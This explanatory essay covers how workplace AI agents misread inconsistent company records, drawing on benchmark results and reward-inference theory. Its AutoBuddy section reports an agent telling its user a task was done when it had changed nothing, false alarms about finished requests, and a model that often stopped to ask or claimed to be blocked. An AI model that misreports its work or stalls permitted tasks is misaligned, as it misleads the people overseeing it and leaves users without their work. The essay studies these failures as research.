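# How inconsistent organizational records mislead workplace AI agents about what people want

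## What workplace agents read, and what counts as misreading it

A workplace agent is an AI system built on a language model that reads an organization's records and acts in the organization's software for someone who works there. A record is any stored trace of work, such as an email, a chat message, a support ticket, a database row, a policy document or a log entry. Earlier office assistants mostly answered questions with text. An agent can send an email, edit a file or change a customer's entry, and some agents now start work without being asked.

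People wrote most of those records for each other, for an auditor, or because a form required it, and few of them expected a machine to read what they wrote. An agent has to infer what people want from records that many people wrote at different times, and it can get this wrong even when its own goal is sound.

The products are recent. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that teams share and can run on a schedule. OpenAI's accountants use one to prepare parts of the month-end close. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced Scout, which draws on a person's chats, email, calendar and contacts and acts "without needing to be prompted each time". OpenAI's Dots followed in September. A Dots agent with no assigned task looks for ways to help, and has read-only access while it does so. In *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, Riley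 (2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The agent noticed the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for approval. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google's new Gemini agent, in private preview since October, works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365.

### Finding the records

The context for office work lies in documents, files, messages, emails, tickets and project trackers. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* lists these and says that the most accurate answer is "often spread across them". In its example, ChatGPT prepares a briefing for a client call from the account's Slack channel, emails with the client, notes from the last call and any support tickets that staff have escalated since. The resulting summary combines records that different groups of people wrote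 for different purposes.

A company's archive is far too large for a language model to take in at once, so the agent searches it first and puts what it finds into the model's input, a process usually called retrieval. Microsoft's documentation of the index behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, describes two methods that work together. Keyword search matches words. The semantic index turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and places texts with similar meanings near each other, so a query can find a passage that shares none of its words. If someone looks for the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". But the index measures only similarity, and two departments can use the same word in similar sentences to mean different things.

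Search coverage also varies between users. Copilot shows each user only what they already have permission to open, and its index covers their own mailbox but not shared, delegated or archived ones. Two employees can therefore ask Copilot the same question and get answers based on different evidence, and neither may find a complaint in a shared customer-service mailbox through the index. For questions about the current state of things, OpenAI's tool ranks sources "by recency and quality". This is a sensible default, but the newest message in a thread may not come from the person with authority to decide.

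An agent that finds the right source may also still misread it. *WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,151 questions about five simulated workspaces and sorts the knowledge in them into documents, tables and a map of which files feed which. Each form needs its own kind of lookup. A text search cannot add up a column, and a table query will not show which spreadsheets feed a report. In one condition, four models received only the tools that each question required. They chose the right kinds of source almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 to 99.8 out of 100, but their answers scored between 56.1 and 75.3 percent. Part of the shortfall arose because the agents opened only 67 to 79 percent of the particular files and tables they needed, and the rest arose later, when they combined information or did calculations.

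### Why nobody can simply tell the agent

Better instructions help only up to a point, a limit economists have studied in contracts for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the instructions people give an AI system with contracts between people, which almost never cover every contingency. It argues that human contracts work anyway because law, custom and shared culture supply the missing terms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can write a complete contract for a language model, since such a contract would have to specify the right action for every possible state of the world.

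People leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, and the request can then have several reasonable readings, each of which the assistant could carry out. A newcomer lacks the knowledge that is obvious to a manager after ten years in a company. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on requirements that users never state, gives the example of someone who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing the phone completely follows the literal request, but the person may well want emergency contacts to get through.

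Sometimes even the request is hard to spot. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a test of email agents, lists more than ten ways to make a request without asking a question, such as stating a wish, saying that the sender still lacks a figure, or mentioning that someone else wanted to know.

So the agent has to infer the want, meaning what a person or group would have it do or bring about, whether or not anyone has stated it. The records contain some of the missing detail. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants on mobile phones, divides the details that an instruction leaves open into two groups. An agent can recover habits and stable preferences from past activity, but it must ask about the circumstances of the present occasion, which past activity does not show. The benchmark's makers assigned each detail to exactly one group. An office archive has no such labels, and it will often contain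 something that looks like the answer to a question only the manager can settle. Agents do not reliably make up for this by asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) finds that when users leave the limits of a task unclear, agents respect those limits less and seldom ask about them.

Agents regularly infer context that the records leave out. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Context Engineering 2.0* when they write that human listeners infer missing context from shared knowledge and the situation, but that machines "at least at present, lack this ability". The same paper elsewhere credits current agents with inferring some implicit intentions. The difficulty is inferring the missing context correctly, which depends on the agents' assumptions about how the records came about. Reward-inference theory makes this dependence precise.

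### AutoBuddy

The fullest public account of the whole process, from inbox to action, is Microsoft's *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an agent of the same name and the simulated company built to test it. The agent isn't given tasks, so it has to find out what work its user owes other people and then do it.

It works in separate sessions. The first is read-only and builds a work profile of the employee, covering their identity, role and projects. Its instructions tell it to treat two project names as one project only if a record explicitly links them as the same project or two separate signals suggest it. A second read-only session searches mail, chat, calendar and files for tasks. It opens every message from a human in the period before classifying it. It keeps direct requests, promises the employee made, follow-ups and action items from meetings,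 and excludes colleagues' tasks, updates that require no action and automated notices. For each task, it records the requester, a due date (marked as stated or inferred) and the supporting evidence, including the source record, author, time and an excerpt. It also writes a short brief with an objective.

A fresh session with write permission receives the task as the mining session described it. It reads the cited records, follows them to related ones, and then carries out the task.

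The test company has a six-month history, from March to September 2026. Chen and colleagues drew 120 tasks from it for 44 simulated employees. In 49 tasks, the employee must change entries in business systems, such as by sending the invoices that a stated rule selects or closing the support tickets that a policy covers. Another 54 require a document or a message about one. The remaining 17 concern headcount reports and machine-learning experiments. The history also includes requests that someone has already answered, requests to colleagues, and background material.

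The benchmark grades discovery by checking whether the agent cited the record containing the request. It grades execution by comparing the workspace before and after. An agent's own report that it has finished counts for little by itself. The end-to-end score is an average over the tasks, from 0 to 1, and a task the agent never found scores zero.

Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each. End-to-end scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.698. Seven of the models show the spread:

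| Model | Tasks missed, of 120 | Execution score on tasks found | End-to-end score | Closed requests it listed but treated as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.3 | 0.739 | 0.698 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.676 | 0.635 | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3 | 0.548 | 0.541 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.7 | 0.582 | 0.470 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.3 | 0.430 | 0.297 | 32% |
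| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.7 | 0.471 | 0.234 | 100% |

Weak models fail many tasks by overlooking them. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked half of its tasks, which accounted for 65 percent of the credit it lost. Most models in the middle of the ranking find most of the work but often don't finish it. Five of them made a change of the required kind, such as sending the email or updating the entry, in only 72 to 78 percent of the tasks they took up. The five strongest models miss between three and nine tasks per run. They lose their credit while doing the work, through wrong or incomplete content, the wrong recipient or channel, or stopping to ask. They lose the most on tasks in business systems, which make up about 40 percent of all tasks but 48 to 56 percent of the credit these models lost, because the agent must change every entry that a policy selects and no others.

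GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception to the pattern. It found nearly everything but ranked seventh because 41 percent of its executions ended with a question or a report that it was blocked.

Across all runs, the agents raised 1,663 false alarms, which were tasks that nobody was waiting for. In 60 percent of cases, the workspace showed that someone had answered the request on an earlier day, and in 28 percent the request was to a colleague. Of the records the agents cited, 99.6 percent exist in the employee's workspace, so the agents mostly misjudged what real records meant for their user. A reviewer who checks only that a cited record exists would miss nearly all of these errors.

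One of the failures is debatable. One person sent two requests on the same day. An email asked for every unsent invoice with a balance of 1,500 or more, whatever its due date. A chat message asked for unsent invoices that were past due and had any positive balance. GPT-6 Luna merged the two into one task, asked which rule to apply, sent nothing and scored zero on both. Under the benchmark's rules, both requests were valid and the agent should have carried out each. But a careful human assistant might also have asked, because in a real finance department the second message could easily be a correction of the first.

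The benchmark can mark the question as a failure because its makers know that the two requests do not conflict. They wanted an organization whose people, events and documents are "mutually consistent", so that every task would have a known right answer. Software generates a dated history of events, then uses it to compute the correct outcomes and produce the mail, chat and files. The build fails if a task refers to a document that has no exact revision behind it. Before any agent starts, an automatic check confirms that every request states what its correct answer depends on, such as the recipients. This is a reasonable way to build a test, since grading an agent requires a known answer. But it leaves little room for a handbook that no longer matches practice, or for two departments that define the same term differently.

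AutoBuddy therefore measures how well agents perform when the records agree. The same agents would presumably do worse with less consistent records, and tests on changing and conflicting records, such as *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), can measure how much worse. AutoBuddy's scores may, however, understate how well current products perform, because the 17 models tested do not include GPT-6 Astra, which Riley reports powers Dots.

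Benchmarks made from real work have other limits. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned a company's archive of agent sessions into 852 tasks, and the best system scored 0.663 on a subset of 120 that people had checked by hand. Comparing this with AutoBuddy's similar top score is not very informative, because agents in *EnterpriseClawBench* receive the task in a prompt. Outsiders also cannot inspect the data, which contain internal business content. Simulations can fail to reproduce the timing of human work. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use and measured how far people's calls on AI tools came in bursts, on a scale from -1 to 1. The real users, mostly students, scored 0.787, while a language model that decided at the same points in time whether to seek help scored 0.166.

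### Wrong goal, wrong reading

Two errors can lead an agent to do something nobody wanted. Objective misspecification is an error in the goal or instruction the agent received. Environment misspecification is a mismatch between what the records mean and what the agent takes them to mean. It misleads the agent even when the goal is right. Chen and colleagues use neither term, but two of the failures they trace step by step fit them fairly well.

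In the first, a colleague asked in chat which jobs in an experiment had failed and why, and added that she or he had still had nothing on it "by email". GPT-5.6 Sol's mining session wrote an objective that covered the jobs and the reasons and dropped the email. The executing session identified both failed jobs, with the correct causes and exit codes, and posted them in the chat. It scored zero. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the email in its objective, sent the same facts by that route and got full credit. The executing session of GPT-5.6 Sol had read the workspace correctly and pursued the goal it received, and that goal lacked a piece. (For the agent as a whole the trouble began with a misreading, since the mining session had the full message in front of it. A reading error at one stage can become an objective error at the next.)

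In the other case, GPT-5.4 mini's objective was to update a project review document and send it back to the requester, which was close to what the requester wanted. While searching, the agent found a reply from its own user saying "Sent this over already". The reply was genuine, but it belonged to an older, closed email thread. The agent took it as proof that the work was done, reported it as done and changed nothing. It never opened the notes document the requester had named in chat. Rewording the goal would hardly have helped, because the agent would still have believed the job was finished.

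The two errors also call for different checks. In the first case, a manager can reread the objective and see that the email is missing. In the second, the objective looks fine and the agent's report cites a real message from an employee, so finding the fault requires knowing which thread the message belonged to and what it was about.

### The inactive accounts

An invented company shows how the trouble grows once the records stop agreeing. A sales manager there writes to a workplace agent: "clear out the inactive customer accounts by Friday". The agent can read the company's files and chat, and can make changes in both the sales software and the billing system. A search for "inactive" leads it to four records:

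- The sales software marks an account as inactive after 90 days without an order.
- In the billing system, an account is inactive when the contract has ended.
- An old staff handbook has a rule to delete inactive accounts after 12 months.
- A later chat message asks colleagues to keep seasonal customers.

For many customers the differences will not matter, but for some they determine the outcome. A garden centre places one large order each March and has a contract that runs for two more years. In October it is inactive in the sales software but active in billing, and the chat message probably covers it. A café let its contract lapse in August but bought coffee cups last week, so it is active in the sales software and inactive in billing. A third customer has had neither an order nor a contract for ten months. It is inactive in both systems but still safe under the handbook, provided that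 the handbook is still in force and that its 12 months run from the last order or the end of the contract. The rule does not specify when the 12 months start.

"Clear out" is also ambiguous. It could mean deleting the accounts, archiving them or hiding them from a list, and some of these are much harder to undo than others.

Either kind of error could occur here. If the manager wants the accounts archived, but whoever set up the agent gave it a standing instruction to delete them, the objective is wrong. The objective might instead be right, to remove customers the company has finished with, but the agent might rely on the label in the sales software when the manager meant customers whose contracts had ended. That would be environment misspecification, even though every deletion would come with a correct citation. The manager, who works in the sales software all day, may not know that billing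 uses the word differently.

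## How a guess about wants depends on how the records were made

The garden centre's account became "inactive" when a 90-day timer ran out, without anyone at the company making a decision. An agent that knows this will read much less into the label than one that takes it for a colleague's judgement. The two agents have different record models. A record model is an agent's set of assumptions, explicit or not, about how people's wants and circumstances led to the records it sees.

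Researchers in reward inference, a branch of machine learning, can calculate how much depends on those assumptions. They mostly work with simulated robots in small grid worlds. They describe what a person wants with a reward function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the person values it. The robot isn't given this function and has to infer it from what the person did or left behind. When the evidence consists of actions, this is called inverse reinforcement learning.

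### What an unbroken vase shows

Much of what a workplace agent reads is a by-product of work and was never meant as an instruction. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) asked what a robot can learn from by-products alone. In their main example, Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot has never watched her move, but it can infer that she probably cares about the vase, because the vase is still whole and relatively few ways of moving around the room would have avoided breaking it.

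The calculation needs two models. One covers Alice: she chooses almost at random between actions of similar value, and nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest. The other covers the room and specifies what each action does to it. Together they give the probability of any complete history of the room under any reward function. The robot sees only the final state, s₀, so it adds up every history that could have produced it:

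p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀

θ stands for the weights in the reward function, such as how much Alice minds a broken vase. The robot chooses the θ that makes the observed state most probable.

Shah and colleagues tested this in five simulated settings. They compared their robot with one that followed the stated instruction literally and with two cautious ones that penalized side effects. With the vase in Alice's way, their robot walked around it. In a setting with three apple trees, the robot had no instruction. It saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more, while neither cautious robot picked any.

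In the battery test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. One of two batteries had gone, and the train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and kept it supplied, even when its instructions mentioned only the purple door. The cautious robots treated using up a battery as damage. (The successful robot also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because a missing battery fits that explanation almost as well. Here the mistake did no harm.)

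The last setting is the most relevant to an office archive. The vase is far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice would not have broken it however she felt about vases, so the unbroken vase is no evidence of what she wants. The robot gives broken vases a weight near zero and walks straight through the vase, while both cautious robots avoid it. Until somebody proposes a mass deletion, nobody in an office has a reason to write that seasonal customers must be kept. An agent that searches the archive before then will find no objection, and it should conclude very little from that.

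The robot went wrong here partly because it knew exactly where Alice had started. When it is unsure of her starting point, it has to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase, so the unbroken vase is again some evidence that she wanted to keep it intact.

Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot knows exactly how the room works, and the researchers chose by hand which features it should count. A robot that doesn't know how the room works can hardly tell whether a person caused some feature of the room or whether that feature would have appeared anyway. Likewise, an office agent that doesn't know about the 90-day timer will credit the timer's change to a person.

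### The options behind a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought demonstrations, corrections, instructions and even the state of a room under one formula by treating each of them as a choice. A person who switches off a robot could have let it carry on. A room with a whole vase is one of the rooms Alice could have left behind. The options that a person actually had make up the choice set, C. The formula also needs a grounding, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, because pressing a switch or uttering a sentence has no reward of its own. With that in place, the probability that the person picks option c is

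P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

where r is the reward and β, the rationality parameter, measures how consistently the person picks what they value most. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option available. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence.

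The formula's denominator depends on the choice set, so if the robot adds an option that nobody ever picked, the meaning of every pick that people did make changes. Jeon and colleagues noted that when nobody lists the options, "we may get it wrong". Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) models human feedback with the same formula and the same explicit choice sets.

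When someone fills in a field, they choose from the options the form offers, so a guess about what they want should take those options into account. "High priority" on a support ticket suggests less urgency if the menu also offered "urgent" than if "high" was the top option.

Economists face the same problem when they infer shoppers' preferences from purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) explains that the standard method, which follows Daniel McFadden's 1974 work, assumes that the economist can see what each buyer was choosing between. Often the economist can't, and then the basic argument from choices to preferences no longer holds. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the available options alone determine what people choose, so their choices reveal nothing about their preferences.

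The same purchases can imply different preferences, depending on which options buyers are assumed to have considered. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimated what share each brand would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, when the estimate assumed that the choice sets were known, brand K ranked first with 29 percent and brand O fourth with 17 percent. When it allowed for unobserved choice sets, O ranked first with 50 percent and K fourth with 10 percent. The true shares are unknown, so the comparison cannot prove that the second ranking is right.

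What people know about their options matters too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers a person's tastes, beliefs and weaknesses together. In one example, someone walks through a neighbourhood where the noodle shop has closed. They may have set out for noodles without knowing this, but an observer who assumes full knowledge will never consider that explanation. In another, the person ends up at a donut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian cafe on the third. Counting visits would suggest that they prefer donuts, but the model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe, because someone who passes a donut shop may give in to temptation. Similarly, an agent that counts how often staff use an old workaround could wrongly conclude that they prefer it, when nobody has told them about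 the new procedure.

### Ten contact forms

In an invented example, a company tells its workplace agent to contact each customer in the way the customer would like best. The agent finds ten records from an old contact form, seven giving "phone" and three giving "post". The form offered only those two options, but the agent can now use email as well.

Suppose that all ten customers have the same tastes and that the agent considers only two hypotheses. Under hypothesis E, the customers value email at 2, phone at 1 and post at 0. Under hypothesis P, they value phone at 2, email at 1 and post at 0. The agent initially thinks the two are equally likely, and the rationality parameter is 1.

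With the form as it really was, a customer under E ticks "phone" with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 73 percent. Under P the figure is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 88 percent. If the agent wrongly believes that the form also offered email, it has to add a term for email to each denominator, and the predictions change:

| | Real form (phone, post) | Imagined form (email, phone, post) |
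|---|---|---|
| Chance of "phone" under E | 73% | 24% |
| Chance of "phone" under P | 88% | 67% |
| Chance of "post" under E | 27% | 9% |
| Chance of "post" under P | 12% | 9% |
| Odds after seven "phone" and three "post" | 3.1 to 1 for E | 1,097 to 1 for P |

On the real form, each "phone" record is weak evidence for P, multiplying its odds by about 1.2, while each "post" record multiplies the odds for E by about 2.3. "Post" is stronger evidence because people who love the phone seldom tick "post", whereas people who would rather have had an email are less attached to the phone and tick "post" more often. Three "post" records therefore outweigh seven "phone" records, and the odds are about 3 to 1 for email.

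On the imagined form, "post" is equally unlikely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds. Each "phone" now looks like a customer who turned down email, and it multiplies the odds for P by 2.7. Seven of them bring the odds to about 1,100 to 1. The agent will therefore, with high confidence, phone people who would probably rather have an email.

More records from the same form make this worse. With 14 "phone" records and six "post" records, the correct odds rise to nearly 10 to 1 for E, while the mistaken agent's odds reach 1.2 million to 1 for P.

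The lack of email ticks gives the agent a clue, because somebody should have ticked email if it had been on the form. Even under P, ten forms in a row without an email tick would happen only about 6 percent of the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a trillion. An agent would become suspicious if it checked whether either hypothesis fits the records well, but not if it only compared the two with each other, because P would keep fitting better.

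### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) named this error and classified its types in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

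If a person picks an option that the agent thought was impossible, the agent knows its assumptions are wrong and can fall back on a safe default. For example, an agent that believed the contact form offered only phone and email would discover its mistake the first time it saw "post" in a record. But if the agent believes the form offered an option that was never there, no recorded choice will contradict that belief.

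Freedman and colleagues therefore studied the cases in which the person's choice looks possible to the robot. They classed these cases by whether the robot assumes too few options, too many, or a mixture with some missing and some invented. They also labeled each case A if the person had access to the best of all the options that either of them considered, and B if not. They simulated 24 trials per class in four grid worlds where a robot crosses terrain with lava. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set.

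| Class | Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | -0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some invented | Yes | -0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some invented | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. In A2, errors helped slightly on average. Freedman and colleagues prove why the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly. If the person would make the same choice from either the real set or the assumed one, swapping the two sets changes the sign of the regret but not its size. If both versions are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

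That neutrality holds only on average, when every error is as likely as its reverse, so it is less reassuring in an office. If a company has one contact form and its agent always assumes people had more options than the form gave them, the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel out.

B3 is the worst class because it can reverse the inference. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumes that the person could have taken shorter routes with less lava, so it infers that the person wants long walks and lava. The same can happen in an office if an old form offered only post and fax. Customers who like email best, then phone, then post, then fax, all tick "post". If the agent thinks they could have ticked email, phone or post, it infers that they like post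 best, when they like it least of those three.

The mean regret of 2.059 depends heavily on the worst of the 24 trials, which had a regret of 24.7, half of the total. B3 errors are usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, and 24 trials are too few to estimate how often they are disastrous.

Freedman and colleagues drew those choice sets at random, but real people's options are not random. They added one test with a more realistic cause. Many people associate the word "goal" with the end of a journey, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The best route avoided the lava and did not end there. The robot assumed the person had considered that route and rejected it. Regret was 0.666, about three times the B2 average. By the paper's definitions this is a B2 case, since the robot's set contained everything the person considered plus one better route.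 The test used a single grid world and a simulated person, but it is plausible that two parties would understand one word differently.

If E is true, the contact form also belongs in B2. The best option, email, exists only in the agent's version of the form. If P is true, the same mistake belongs in A2 and pushes the agent towards the right answer. The agent can't tell from the records which case applies.

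Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely, and that it might check the set with the person. Assuming a large set suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid the worst case. It would not have helped the agent with the contact form, because that agent's only error was to assume one option too many, but checking the set would have helped.

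### When a small error is enough

The choice set is only one part of a record model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors a robot can make about the link between wants and behaviour and still recover the right reward function. They call the robot's assumption about this link a behavioural model.

Any departure from optimal behavior can mislead a robot that assumes people always act optimally. The noisy model in the formula above is more robust. It can still identify the best actions for anyone who takes them most often, but it can recover the full ranking of possible courses of action only if everything in the model except the value of β is correct. These results assume unlimited data, so collecting more of the same records won't fix the problem.

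The same paper showed that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee exactly the right answer when there is an error about the environment, such as a wrong idea of what an action leads to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, where both rank every course of action alike, to 1. They prove that an error about the environment, however small, removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5, and at that distance the inferred reward function is almost unrelated to the true one. A year earlier, they had presumed that a nearly correct picture of the environment would give a nearly correct result. A slightly wrong estimate of how much people discount the future also removes any guarantee below 0.5. Slight errors in the observed behaviour are worse, since no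 continuous behavioural model can then guarantee any distance below 1.

A toy example shows how a small error about the environment can lead to a wrong guess about what a person wants. Pressing a button leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B the other half, and a person's behaviour shows that a press is worth 1 to them on average. An observer believes that A comes up 51 percent of the time. Under that belief, a reward function that values A at 100 and B at -102 fits the behaviour, since 0.51 × 100 - 0.49 × 102 is about 1. But with the true odds, the same reward function makes a press worth -1. An error of one percentage point could therefore lead the observer to avoid a button that the person likes to press.

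The example also shows the limits of the theorem. It needs extreme values that cancel out, and an observer with good reason to rule those out would be much safer. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one stays among those allowed. They prove that a guarantee is missing, but not that typical inferences fail. There is some experimental evidence about typical cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

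The same article describes a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learners that try to infer both the wants and the behavioural model from a single stream of behaviour. If such a learner prefers simple explanations overall, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the wants wrong. The agent with the contact forms therefore has to get the facts about the form from somewhere other than the ticks on it.

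Stronger assumptions about how people behave are appealing because they narrow down what people might want. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses an example about safe driving to show that assuming people act optimally can leave fewer possible reward functions than assuming they only do reasonably well. This gives the robot a more precise answer, but the answer is wrong if the assumption is false. The paper does find that a learner can tolerate some error.

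Misjudging how consistently people choose (their rationality level) is a less serious error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) shows that this error amounts to multiplying the whole reward function by a constant, which leaves the order of preferences unchanged. Its upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10 percent error causes little loss.

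The contact form roughly supports this. With the real choice set and β at 2, the odds for E rise from 3:1 to 136:1. With β at 0.5, they are almost even, at 1.1:1 for P. The odds can switch to favor P because the agent has only two fixed hypotheses and cannot rescale them. But no value of β raises the odds for P above about 1.3:1, whereas one imaginary tick box raised them to 1,097:1.

### The objection that this is only a false belief

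Someone could fairly object that "environment misspecification" is an inflated term for an ordinary mistake. The agent with the contact forms had a good goal, but a false belief about a form led it to a false belief about customers, and then to unwelcome phone calls. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) traces a bad action to a wrong belief about the current situation, to preferences for bad outcomes, or to a failure to turn beliefs and preferences into the right action. Under that scheme, a wrong record model is just a wrong belief. Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise treat every kind of misspecification in a single framework, as a difference between the assumed behavioural model and the real one.

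A mistake about the environment can also become a mistake about the objective. In reward inference, this happens because the robot pursues the reward function it infers. It happened in AutoBuddy when one session misread a request and handed the next session an incomplete objective.

The objection is right that environment misspecification is a kind of false belief, and it needs no separate category in the mathematics. But it can be harder to correct than most false beliefs. If an agent wrongly believes that one customer prefers the phone, a few more records about that customer will usually correct the mistake. A false belief about how the records were made affects how the agent interprets every new record, so more records can entrench it, as they did with the contact forms.

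It also calls for a different repair. The agent needed one fact about the form. Its instruction was already right, and a bigger archive would only have made the agent more confident. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point formally. It considers two possible worlds that differ only in a region where people's feedback is faulty. A learner with a limited number of questions may be unable to tell the worlds apart, but the difficulty disappears if it can direct its questions to that region. For the contact form, the agent could check an old copy or ask the person who built it. There are limits to how far an agent can settle such doubts by looking things up.

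The distinction also changes who could have known about the problem. Rereading the instruction can expose a wrong objective, but it would not have helped the manager here. The web team knew what was on the form, as did every customer who looked for an email box and didn't find one. The company that trained the language model could not have known. Calling the error a false belief is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide whom to ask.

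### How far the formulas describe a language model

A workplace agent reads and produces text without running these formulas. It has no stored list of hypotheses with a probability for each, and no explicit choice set or β. The figure of 1,097 to 1 is therefore what the evidence would justify if the assumption about the form were true, not an estimate of how confident a real product would be.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, and told them after each round which flight the user had wanted. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 81 percent of the time after the fifth round. None of the eight language models reached 60 percent, and most hardly improved after the first round. Human volunteers also fell well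 short of the program. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* adds that models not trained for the task often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

When Qiu and colleagues trained three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including its wrong ones, accuracy rose from about 37 percent to between 68 and 76 percent. Training on the users' true choices helped less. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internal activity of these models. The model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses agreed with the program on 84 percent of recommendations, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on true choices and little more than chance for the untrained version. The Bayesian-trained model's internal activity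 contained something like a belief about the user's tastes, and altering that belief partly altered its recommendations. The analogy with Bayesian inference therefore has some physical basis in a model trained for the purpose.

These are small or older models, and current products are much more capable. But *BayesBench* (June 2026) found that language models still do not reliably match the Bayesian answer as evidence accumulates, although they recover some of the hidden structure in users' ratings.

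Language models also make assumptions about people, whether or not anyone intended them to. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The models made the same assumption when they inferred preferences from choices. People do too, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. A manager who checks what such an agent has inferred from a colleague's choices may therefore find it sensible, because the manager tends to make the same mistake.

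An office differs from the theory in two further ways. First, the formulas describe one person with one stable reward function, while an archive mixes the wants of many people who may disagree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the assumption of complete preferences among the limitations of rational choice models even for individuals. The second difference favours language models, because a robot in a grid world has only the person's choice as evidence, while an agent may also find, and can understand, an email in which someone complains that the form has no box for email.

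General knowledge can help an agent guess what people want, or it can mislead the agent. A language model has seen many contact forms, and most of them probably offer email, so it is reasonable to assume that a form nobody can see any more did too. In the example, that assumption misleads the agent. The experiments with flights and gambles can't show how often this happens, because in both of them the models saw every option the person had.

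In *Agentic-Priors* (October 2026), a language model supplies only a first guess about a user's preferences, such as how much the user would pay for a feature. A conventional statistical program then updates the guess as the user makes real choices from a known set of options. Using the language model to predict the choices directly was never significantly better and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. The statistical program can't calculate anything without a list of the options, so someone has to find out what they were and write them down.

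## How records fall short of what people wanted

The old contact form had no box for email, so customers who wanted email had to tick "phone" or "post". Data-quality researchers have studied faults like this for decades, though seldom to find out what customers want. Some researchers check whether a company's data matches the world, and others check whether it suits the people who use it. Both approaches help explain how a tidy, valid record can mislead an AI agent.

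### A database as a map of the world

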